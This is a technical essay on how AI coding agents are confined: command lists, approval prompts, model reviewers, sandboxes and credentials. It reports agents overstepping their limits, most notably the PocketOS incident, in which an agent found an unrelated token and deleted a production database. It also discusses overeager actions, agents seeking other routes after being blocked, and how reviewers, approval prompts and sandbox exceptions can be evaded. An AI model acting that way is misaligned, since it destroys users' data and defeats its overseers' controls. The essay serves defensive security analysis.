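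In nearly every product, deny rules override allow rules. GitHub says that deny rules in its Copilot CLI apply even when the user has chosen to allow everything. The code editor Zed goes further, listing built-in security rules that override any rules the user writes.

Products that let users write explicit "ask" rules differ on whether those rules override allow rules. Docker evaluates ask rules last, so a command that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule runs without a prompt. Anthropic's Claude Code evaluates ask rules before allow rules, so the same command prompts the user. Codex applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, but its rules govern which commands may run outside the sandbox. A developer who wants to allow all `git` commands but approve each `git push` can do so with two rules in Claude Code or Codex, but under Docker's order the `git push` rule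 would have no effect.

A rule's specificity also doesn't affect its precedence in Claude Code, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. This can be inconvenient, but it prevents anyone from weakening a deny rule by adding allow rules further down the file.

Matching commands against rules takes some work because one line of shell text can contain several commands. Claude Code splits such a line and requires permission for every part, and a single forbidden part blocks the whole line. If it can't parse a command, it asks for approval. Codex splits simple lines in the same way and lets rule writers attach examples that should and shouldn't match. It tests these examples when it loads the rule, which catches many mistakes before the rule is used.

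### Text and effects

A deny rule checks only a command and its arguments, but the command's effect also depends on the state of the machine when it runs, including the contents of every script it will run.

Even when it works as designed, a command list can't detect a change in what a script does, because it checks only the text of the command. Suppose a script named `report.sh` prints the number of responses to a survey, and a colleague edits it so that it also saves the number to a file. If the agent runs `./report.sh` before and after the edit, any command list will give the same result both times, although the script now writes data as well as reading it.

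To check the script before running it, a harness would also have to read any programs the script starts and work out what all that code will do with the files it finds. No algorithm can do this for every program, and it is a large task even for ordinary ones.

The mismatch also causes rules to block harmless actions. For example, a rule against `rm` stops an agent from removing an empty temporary file it created a minute earlier.

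Many commands can have the same effect, so a denylist is complete only if its author has thought of all of them. Chen and Lin examined 1,709 denylists from public software projects in June 2026 and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully cover the operations they were meant to block.

A command list only partly meets Anderson's criteria. It sits outside the model, and the harness consults it whenever the agent calls the shell. But it checks only the commands, not the file accesses that result from them. Testers can verify that a pattern matches the text it should, but not that the list as a whole prevents deletion.

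Anthropic writes that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Cursor calls its approval settings best-effort guardrails. But Ona, whose product also runs coding agents, says its denylist protects against threats including malicious prompt injection. That claim is too strong because the denylist matches text that an attacker may influence. Ona also offers a kernel-level list that blocks programs for every process on the machine, including processes that the agent's commands start.

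### Denylists, allowlists and what they are good for

The principle of fail-safe defaults holds that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it, because people who write rules forget things. If they leave a useful command off an allowlist, the system blocks it, and the user usually notices at once and adds it. A harmful command left off a denylist will run, and nobody may notice until files have been deleted.

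This favours allowlists, provided that commands outside the list are refused or carefully reviewed and that the entries are narrow. In practice, many entries are broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written their own allow rules for the shell. It puts those who allow any shell command at 5%, and those who allow a programming-language interpreter at another 43%. Allowing an interpreter is almost as permissive as allowing any command, because an interpreter will run whatever program it receives. Anthropic now sets such broad rules aside when a model reviews the agent's actions, because the commands they allow would otherwise skip the review.

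Even an incomplete denylist is useful against accidents. An agent that has misunderstood a request has no reason to disguise the command, so it will usually write it in its most common form, the one the list's author had in mind. The check is free and nearly instant, gives the same answer to the same text every time, and works even when the user is tired. A dozen deny rules for operations that no ordinary task needs, such as formatting a disk, are therefore a sensible precaution on any machine.

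Blocking a command becomes less useful once the agent has been refused, because it may look for another way to finish its task. Harnesses try to discourage this with written instructions. Ona's error message, for example, tells the agent not to retry the blocked command. This instruction is itself a prompt rule and has the same weaknesses as other prompt rules.

### The default rules of six products

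Zhong and colleagues compared the rules that six harnesses apply before the user changes any settings.

| Product | Default rules for shell commands | Rules users can add | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150, not public | Wildcard patterns | Ask before writing | Ask |
| Codex CLI | 120 | Command prefixes | Allow | Ask before reading, deny writing |
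| OpenCode | 10 | Wildcard patterns | Allow | Ask |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | Regular expressions | Ask before writing | Deny |
| Cursor | None | Wildcard patterns, to allow only | Allow | Allow |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | Regular expressions, to allow or deny | Ask before writing | Deny |

The rule counts are a poor guide to safety. They mix rules that allow commands with rules that block them, so a product with more rules may just interrupt users less. Cursor had no default rules, but its developer says terminal commands need the user's approval by default, so the empty list is cautious. The size of the code behind the rules is more informative, because someone has to verify that code. OpenCode's filter takes about 800 lines and VS Code Copilot's about 5,600. Outsiders can't verify Claude Code's rules because Anthropic hasn't published them.

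The last two columns vary considerably, even though the products do the same job. Gemini CLI's file tools may not access anything outside the project, while Cursor's could read and write there freely. These policies apply only to the file tools. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes tool approval, terminal command approval and the sandbox as separate layers, so tightening one does not tighten the others. Defaults also change quickly. The "ask" entries for Claude Code describe its Manual mode, which is no longer the usual default.

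### Human approval

Actions that the lists neither allow nor block go to a reviewer, traditionally the user. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. A later figure, from August 2026, is 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are harmless, an attentive user should approve 97% of them. Anthropic notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they can be critical when they read. But people reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and they have little reason to object to a command to run the tests.

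For an experiment on approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each additional prompt.

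The testers were working in a test environment, where a wrong answer had no consequences for them, and a developer guarding a real project would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because it stayed the same throughout, although the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even if careful developers caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still miss almost half.

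Approval prompts do badly on the first of Anderson's criteria because users can switch them off, and many do. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had either worked in the mode that skips permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. A prompt can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that could let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. It now reads them only after the user has accepted.

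The agent cannot tamper with the person, but it writes the command on which the person's judgement depends. Nobody can analyse a person completely, and the best available substitute is a study like the one above, which had a discouraging result.

A strict approval policy can leave a machine less protected than a moderate one, because frequent prompts frustrate users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some frustrated users of OpenAI's Codex switch to a mode with no restrictions, some write very broad allow rules, and some approve commands they don't understand. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to compromise by approving actions automatically about twice as often as beginners, but also interrupting the agent more often when they see it going wrong. Interrupting works for mistakes that unfold slowly, but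 not for a command that deletes everything in two seconds.

### A second model as reviewer

Developers have begun to give the reviewer's job to a model, because models don't get tired. In Claude Code's Auto mode, read-only tools and edits inside the project run without review. Most shell commands, web requests and actions outside the project go to a second model, the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works.

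The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls so that instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. A fast first stage outputs only "block" or "don't block" and leans towards blocking. Actions that it flags go to a slower second stage, which reasons before deciding.

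Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had pursued the user's goal by means the user hadn't authorised. In one example of this behaviour, an agent asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project) set about deleting branches on the shared server. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. With the second stage added, the system blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls but missed 17% of the overeager ones, a trade-off Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer interruptions.

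Anthropic often says the classifier catches 83% of overeager actions, which is the same result as the 17% miss rate. Both figures come from 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic says it has found no rewording of the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

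A catch rate of 83% sounds high until the attempts add up. If an agent makes ten dangerous attempts and the reviewer has an independent 83% chance of stopping each, the chance that it stops all ten is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 84%.

Real attempts are not independent. A reviewer that correctly blocks a deletion will probably block the same deletion again, which lowers the true figure, but an agent that learns from each refusal and changes its approach raises it. Claude Code returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every attempt in an unbroken series were dangerous, the first limit would reduce the chance of a success to 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Most sessions contain no dangerous attempt, so the calculation matters mainly for agents that run for days and for attackers who can try repeatedly.

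Later tests gave better results on easier or different material. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they stopped six that the classifier let through. The classifier's catch rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also had the safety organisation Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

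Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

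The classifier seems to be a better safeguard than a typical user who clicks through approval prompts. It may not be better than an attentive expert, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

A model reviewer does better than a prompt rule by Anderson's criteria, because the harness can enforce its verdict. It fails the third criterion, verifiability, because nobody can verify a neural network by inspection. It also resists tampering only partly, since, as Li and colleagues point out, any reviewer has to read the action it judges, and the agent wrote that text. Codex's reviewer also reads tool output and the agent's justification. Codex and Claude Code both follow the principle of fail-safe defaults when the reviewer breaks down. When Li and colleagues made the reviewing model fail or return nonsense, the harness blocked the action every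 time. Cursor warns users that its similar classifier "is not a security boundary".

Claude Code checks its deny rules before it consults the classifier, so a user can combine the two. For example, a rule against formatting disks blocks the common form of the command even when the classifier would have allowed it.

OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, runs most commands inside a sandbox without review, and the reviewing model considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI says the model replaces the person who approves these requests and gives the agent no new permissions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so users had to step in three times instead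 of 720.

In tests with artificial cases, the same reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues expect that such reviewers will never give firm guarantees. Only the sandbox protected against the 9,280 actions that this reviewer never saw. In Li and colleagues' audit, sandboxing was the only control that met all three of Anderson's criteria and that users can put around a whole agent.

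## Sandboxes and what they confine

Sandboxes do well on Anderson's criteria because they restrict what a program does, regardless of how the command that started it was worded. Before the program starts, the harness sets which files, devices and network addresses the program may use. The operating system, or a layer beneath it, then enforces those limits on the program and anything it starts.

A permission prompt determines whether a command runs, whereas a sandbox limits what the command can reach once it is running. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* treats the two as answers to different questions. A user who wrongly approves a command exposes everything their account can reach, unless the command runs in a sandbox, which limits the exposure to what the sandbox allows.

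Containers are harder to classify because many developers use them only to package a program with its own files and libraries, so that it runs the same way on every machine. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* lists consistent environments as a benefit of sandboxing alongside security. Whether a container also confines an agent depends on what the developer has connected to it. If the container has write access to the home folder, the agent can still delete the user's documents. Connecting the container to the Docker service, which starts and manages containers, is riskier still. Anthropic warns that access to this service amounts to access to the host computer, which the sandbox is supposed to protect.

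Gemini CLI can combine the two uses of containers. A developer can run the program in one container and have it start a second for the agent's commands, which requires connecting the first container to the host's Docker service. The first container is then a convenient way to install the program, and only the second works as a sandbox.

### How each mechanism works and what has to fail

Some sandboxes hide parts of the machine from a program. On Linux, a namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a system resource. A mount namespace gives them a separate folder tree, and a network namespace gives them separate network connections or none. The open-source program bubblewrap uses namespaces to build a sandbox in four steps.

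1. It creates a mount namespace with an empty folder tree.
2. It attaches selected folders from the host to the tree, each as read-only or writable.
3. It gives up the privileges that a program would need to change this arrangement.
4. It starts the agent's command.

A command run in bubblewrap can't open a folder that was left out of the sandbox, because the folder has no path there. But the command still makes system calls to the host's kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel could let a hostile program break out. Even without such a flaw, the host is exposed if the developer mounts too much of its filesystem in the sandbox.

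Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS can leave the folder tree unchanged and have the kernel check each access against path rules. A process that uses Landlock gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations allowed in each. The same rules apply to every program the process starts, and Zhong and colleagues note that a process can tighten them later but never loosen them. With Seatbelt, the harness writes a profile and passes it to `sandbox-exec`, a system program that starts the command under that profile.

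Seatbelt profiles can contain path patterns, so one rule can protect every Git hooks folder, including folders that don't exist yet. bubblewrap can't do this because it protects a path by mounting something there. If a protected path has no file, Claude Code on Linux therefore puts an empty read-only one there and removes it after the command finishes.

Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, so developers can't count on it lasting. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, explains why Cursor chose it anyway. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Chrome also still relies on Seatbelt.

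Path rules fail if the kernel's check has a flaw, if the rules are too permissive, or if an unconfined program acts on behalf of the confined one. On macOS, for example, programs can control each other through messages called Apple Events. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these by default. If a user allows them, a sandboxed command can launch applications outside the sandbox, and Anthropic says code is then no longer isolated when it runs.

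A seccomp filter is a short set of rules that the Linux kernel applies to each system call before carrying it out. The filter can check which call a program is making, but it can't easily check which file the call concerns, because the program passes only the memory address of the file's name. The filter therefore can't allow writes to a project while blocking writes to a photo album. It can block whole types of request that the agent doesn't need, such as attaching new disks. Cursor combines seccomp with Landlock, and according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex combines it with bubblewrap. The filter leaves a hostile program with fewer kernel flaws to exploit, but one serious flaw in a permitted call is still enough to let the program escape.

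gVisor puts a second kernel in between. It intercepts a container's system calls and handles them in its own kernel, which is an ordinary program written in the language Go. gVisor then makes a more limited set of calls to the host's kernel for anything it can't do itself. A hostile program would have to take over gVisor first and then find another flaw to get from there to the host. In return, some programs run more slowly or not at all, since gVisor has to reproduce whatever they expect from Linux. Google describes it as the strongest isolation available in Gemini CLI.

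A virtual machine effectively gives the agent a separate computer. A program called a hypervisor supplies virtual processors, memory and a virtual disk, which run a complete guest operating system with its own kernel. An agent could become administrator of the guest and format its disk, but the damage would be limited to the host file that stores the virtual disk. To reach the rest of the host, a hostile program would have to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or its virtual devices.

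An agent confined to a virtual machine can still affect the host if the developer shares a writable project folder with the machine, because a script the agent leaves there may later run on the host. Docker's claim that its microVMs, small virtual machines it offers for agents, leave "no path back to the host" is therefore too strong when such a folder is shared. Sharing nothing would prevent this but make the agent less useful. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual desktop, for Codex and acknowledged that it offered much stronger isolation. OpenAI rejected it because Codex needs to work with the user's actual files and tools, and because the Home editions of Windows don't include Windows Sandbox.

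The weakest part of a sandbox is often the code and configuration around the isolation mechanism. Anthropic reports that hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself. This is one company's record, but a plausible explanation is that attackers and researchers have tested the standard mechanisms for years, while a new product's own code has had little testing.

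### Three requests under one policy

Suppose a developer wants an agent to read anything on the machine, write only in the workspace and never reach a disk device. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a format for such policies in Codex, still in beta in mid-2026. Each path gets the value `read`, `write` or `deny`, and the rule for a narrower path overrides the rule for a broader one. Most of this developer's policy takes two lines, `read` for the root of the file system and `write` for the workspace. `write` also allows the agent to rename and delete files.

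On Linux, a harness can enforce the same policy with bubblewrap. It attaches the whole file system as read-only, then attaches the workspace on top as writable. It also replaces `/dev`, the folder of device files, with a small one that contains `/dev/null` and a few other harmless entries. Making the original `/dev` read-only would protect the device files from renaming and deletion, but it wouldn't prevent writing to a disk through its device file, because that data goes to the disk and doesn't change the folder.

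The agent now runs three shell commands under an ordinary user account. The controls respond as follows.

| Request | Command list | Account permissions | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in the workspace | Allows it | Allow it, since the user owns the file | Allows it |
| Add a line to the shell's startup file, `~/.bashrc`, from inside an installation script | Allows it, since the text shows only the script's name | Allow it, since the user owns the file | Refuses, since the home folder is read-only |
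| Write to the disk's block device | May catch the common form of the command | Refuse, since the account has no access to disks | Refuses, since its `/dev` contains no disk |

Only the sandbox stops the change to the startup file. The kernel blocks the write and returns the error "Read-only file system". On macOS, Seatbelt would block the same write with "Operation not permitted".

The result could be different if the developer had started the agent in the home folder, because `~/.bashrc` would then be inside the workspace. Claude Code's shell sandbox, like Anthropic's sandbox runtime, keeps such files read-only even inside the workspace, and no allow rule can override this. Users who want to restrict only network access can turn off file isolation in Claude Code, but this also removes the protection. Codex gives similar protection to the `.git` folder and its own configuration folders,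 if they exist.

Whether the sandbox applies also depends on which tool makes the change. If the agent edited `~/.bashrc` with Claude Code's file tool, the harness would make the change outside the sandbox, and a permission rule or the user would have to stop it.

If the agent runs as administrator, account permissions no longer stop it from writing to the disk, but it still cannot do so because the disk is not accessible from inside the sandbox.

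No control blocks the edit to the source file, because editing it is the agent's job. A bad edit would therefore go through as easily as a good one.

### What five products do by default

Codex and Cursor run shell commands in a sandbox by default. In Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, users have to turn the sandbox on. The table shows the settings in the companies' documentation between June and November 2026.

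| Product | Sandbox at first use | Mechanism | Network access for sandboxed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Closed; new addresses need approval |
| Codex | On | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, its own sandbox on Windows | Closed |
| Gemini CLI | Off | User's choice, including Seatbelt, Docker and gVisor | Open in the default macOS profile |
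| Cursor | On for commands that can run within its limits | Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock and seccomp on Linux | Open to a list of common development sites |
| GitHub Copilot | Off | Microsoft's MXC system, with bubblewrap on Linux | Open |

These defaults keep changing. Zhong and colleagues recorded Landlock as Codex's mechanism, but OpenAI has since moved to bubblewrap. Cursor made its current mode, Auto-review, the recommended default on 29 May 2026. GitHub (2026) released Copilot's local sandbox as a public preview in June. Once a user enables it in the command-line version, it applies to all later sessions, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. Gemini CLI is now mainly for organisations. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, it stopped serving consumer accounts on 18 June 2026, and Google directs those users to its Antigravity products.

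The most important difference is whether the sandbox is on by default. In Claude Code it is off, so unless users change the settings, shell commands have no operating-system boundary around them and users depend on the permission rules and the classifier. Anthropic considers isolation useful but optional in Auto mode. For the mode that skips permission prompts, it tells users to always work inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime.

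Even when a user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, the harness by default runs commands without it if the sandbox can't start because a required program is missing or the computer runs native Windows. This is the opposite of fail-safe defaults, although administrators can change a setting so that Claude Code refuses to start instead. Codex has a cautious default for a different case, recommending read-only access when a folder has no version control and so no history to restore files from.

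Sandboxed commands in Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI's default macOS profile can read most of the machine, including files that hold passwords. Each product confines writes to the workspace and a few other places, such as temporary folders. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added a stricter mode that requires approval for reading outside the workspace, but broad read access remains the default.

An agent that can read many files is less dangerous when it has no network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both file and network isolation. Blocking the network alone isn't enough, because an agent with unrestricted file access could alter the system to gain network access. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* confirms that the Copilot sandbox allows outgoing connections by default, so by this standard it is incomplete until the user configures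 it. This default is deliberate, as the policy described in GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* lets agents install libraries, upload their work and propose changes, all of which need a connection.

Most of these sandboxes also cover only part of the agent. Claude Code's file tools, its hooks and the tool servers it starts on the user's machine run outside the shell sandbox with the user's access. Copilot's built-in tools likewise rely on separate permission checks. Anthropic therefore says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work. Users can cover the rest by running the whole harness in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to an entire program.

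Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in four general-purpose agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming messages, so an attacker who took over the message-handling code could also bypass the file check. A boundary around the whole process avoids this because the operating system does the check.

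### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of three products, mainly because their users differ in what they need and in how well they can supervise an agent.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files disappear after the session. Because none of the code runs on the user's computer, Anthropic designed the boundary to protect its own systems and to protect its customers from one another. The agent can't reach the user's machine, which keeps the machine safe but also prevents the agent from repairing a program in the user's own folder.

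Claude Code needs access to its users' files and shell. Anthropic first let it read freely but required approval for writes, shell commands and network access, assuming that users were developers who could judge a command. Within weeks, users developed approval fatigue. Anthropic then added a process sandbox, which lets commands write in the workspace without a prompt but blocks network access.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts should help people pay attention to each one, since testers in an Anthropic experiment refused less often as a session went on. But the figure doesn't measure accidents, and it may not hold for other users, who may run different commands from Anthropic's staff. At Cursor, Betts and colleagues found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two percentages aren't comparable, because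 one counts prompts and the other counts how often an agent stops, but both companies found that a sandbox can replace many approvals.

In Claude Code's design, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. This is a structural weakness because a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command unconfined.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic judged that people without programming experience can't be expected to evaluate shell commands, so their protection shouldn't depend on them approving exceptions. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and files. It receives only the user's selected folder and Claude's settings folder from the host computer, and the user's passwords stay in the host's password store. Two of the six main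 isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if the agent became administrator of the virtual machine.

In the original version of Cowork, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says the change had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits what that code can reach.

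That is right about the code the agent runs, but the harness now reads untrusted text on the host, where a flaw in it could do more damage. Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there and broke when the virtual machine changed, and some needed to work with programs on the host. Cowork now treats these servers like any other software a user installs, and a company's administrators can control which ones it allows.

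Cowork can share a folder as read-write without allowing deletion, which suits tasks such as adding reports to an archive. Ordinary Linux permissions don't support this well, because write access to a folder normally includes both creating and deleting files. The layer that shares the folder has to block deletion separately.

Cowork's virtual machine also blocks the endpoint detection programs that many companies use to monitor employees' computers for signs of an attack. These programs can detect the virtual machine only as a single process and can't inspect its contents. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company may reasonably prefer a weaker boundary that its security team can monitor, particularly if the agent handles documents from strangers.

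### Too tight for the work, too loose inside

Zhong and colleagues criticize sandboxes for being both too strict and too permissive, a problem they found in 41 of their 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to a graphics processor. In other cases, agents deleted project files that the sandbox let them write, or leaked passwords that users had shared with the sandbox.

Both complaints are fair, and both arise because fixed permissions are hard to fit to varied tasks. A package manager may need to write to a shared folder outside the project. Anthropic lists Docker, most database connections and, on macOS, some widely used cloud tools as problems for Claude Code's sandbox. If the developer widens the policy to allow all of these, the agent can do more damage.

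The sandboxing mechanisms make it hard to adjust a policy while a command is running. bubblewrap and Docker fix the folder tree at startup, and Landlock rules can only become stricter. A command that needs a file outside its limits usually fails, and someone has to decide whether to rerun it with more access. Network access is more flexible in Claude Code because a separate program outside the sandbox handles the connections. That program can hold a connection to an unfamiliar address until the user decides whether to allow it, while the command stays in the sandbox.

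When a command fails in the sandbox, many harnesses offer to rerun it without the sandbox. This gets the work done, but it gives the command all of the user's access when only a small permission was missing. A test that needed to write one temporary file can then write anywhere the user can. Zhong and colleagues report that repeated offers lead users to turn the sandbox off, which brings back the approval problem it was supposed to solve.

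Products differ in how they review such a rerun. Cursor sends it to its classifier. In Claude Code, the reviewer depends on the permission mode, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox without a prompt. A user who allowed every command for a programming language, expecting the sandbox to contain them, may therefore also have approved running them unconfined. Users can require a prompt for every rerun or turn reruns off. OpenAI similarly restricts its own staff to Codex's read-only and workspace-write modes.

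A permanent sandbox exception for one program can also give an agent broad access. Claude Code lets users name commands that always run outside the sandbox, and some users do this for Docker. Anthropic warns that if such a command takes its instructions from a file in the workspace, Claude can write that file and then run the command with the user's full access. It recommends allowing access to an extra folder or network address instead when that is enough.

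Gemini CLI makes narrower exceptions. When the sandbox blocks a command, or when Gemini CLI recognises that a command such as `npm install` will need more access, it shows the user which folders or network access the command needs. If the user agrees, the command gets those permissions for that run only. This still depends on the user's judgement, but a mistaken approval grants only the listed permissions rather than access to the whole account.

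Agents also have to recognise when a sandbox has caused a failure. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's agent kept repeating a blocked command without asking for different permissions. They changed the error output to show which restriction was responsible and sometimes recommend requesting more access. The agent then recovered much more gracefully, and its results in Cursor's internal tests improved significantly. At the time of their report, a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox.

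A stronger boundary can sometimes allow more freedom inside it. Docker's microVM has its own Docker service, so an agent can build and start containers there without access to the host's service. Claude Code's process sandbox can't run Docker. The developer has to set up the project's tools inside the microVM and choose which folders to share, and the agent can still damage anything in a writable shared folder.

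## Credentials and network access

A sandbox limits what an agent can do to the computer it runs on, but much of what people want to protect is on other computers, such as a company's database at a cloud provider or its code on GitHub. To change something there, a program sends a request over the network with a credential, such as a password or key, that proves it has permission. The remote service checks the credential whether or not the program is running in a sandbox. An agent confined to one folder on a laptop can therefore delete the company's database if it can read a key that permits the deletion and the sandbox lets the request out.

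Programs often use access tokens, which are strings of characters that usually work for anyone who has a copy. They are unrelated to the units of text, also called tokens, that models process. In October 2026 an attacker broke into the hosting company Railway and decrypted stored customer settings from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). In November TechRadar reported that customers' keys to AI services were also stolen, which led to about $740,000 of unauthorised use.

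### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the agent came across a credential that didn't match while working in a test environment. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway, which hosted the database. It searched for a key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that key to manage the web addresses of the company's services, but Railway's API also accepted it for deletions. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

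Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old, and the next morning rental companies couldn't find the bookings of arriving customers. Crane published his account before anyone knew whether the rest of the data was recoverable. Railway, which had separate disaster backups at another site, later restored the data and confirmed this to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*).

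Crane and Railway agree that the credential was a Railway access token, but disagree about whether a safer one was available. Crane says every token had full authority. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the widest scope, the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. But these limits determine which projects a token can reach, not which operations it permits. Crane needed a token that could only edit web addresses, and one limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

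When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only the test environment would be affected, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Live Science cautions that models generate such explanations from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so this one is weak evidence of why the agent acted. It is consistent, however, with other cases in which agents broke rules set in their prompts.

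### Capabilities and access lists

The agent's deletion request included an access token that supplied the authority and an identifier that specified the volume. The token would have worked for any volume in the account, so only the agent's own judgement limited the request to test data.

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants permission to use it. An agent with a capability for a test volume could delete that volume, but without a capability for the production volume, it could not even request its deletion.

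Most systems use access lists instead of capabilities. The access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1971, is a table of permissions with a row for each program and a column for each resource. An access list stores a column with its resource, so each file carries a list of who may open it. A capability system stores a row with its program, as a set of references the program holds.

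*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities behave differently, though they may look like two ways of recording the same information. Under an access list, a program can name any file, and the system separately decides whether the program may open it. The program never specifies which of its permissions it means to use. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, and ordinary Unix file permissions are an example. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) later proved that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

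Access tokens fall between ambient authority and capabilities. A program has to choose which token to present, so the authority isn't ambient, but a token like the one at PocketOS doesn't identify a particular resource. Miller and colleagues warn that having distinct keys does little good if the holder tries each one until a door opens, which is much like what an agent does when it searches a disk for a working token.

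### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own folder, where it recorded statistics. The billing file was in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there.

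The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. Blocking writes to every file in the compiler's folder wouldn't have worked, because some users might have had a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would have needed constant updating. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the user would have passed the compiler a reference to the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have had no reference to pass.

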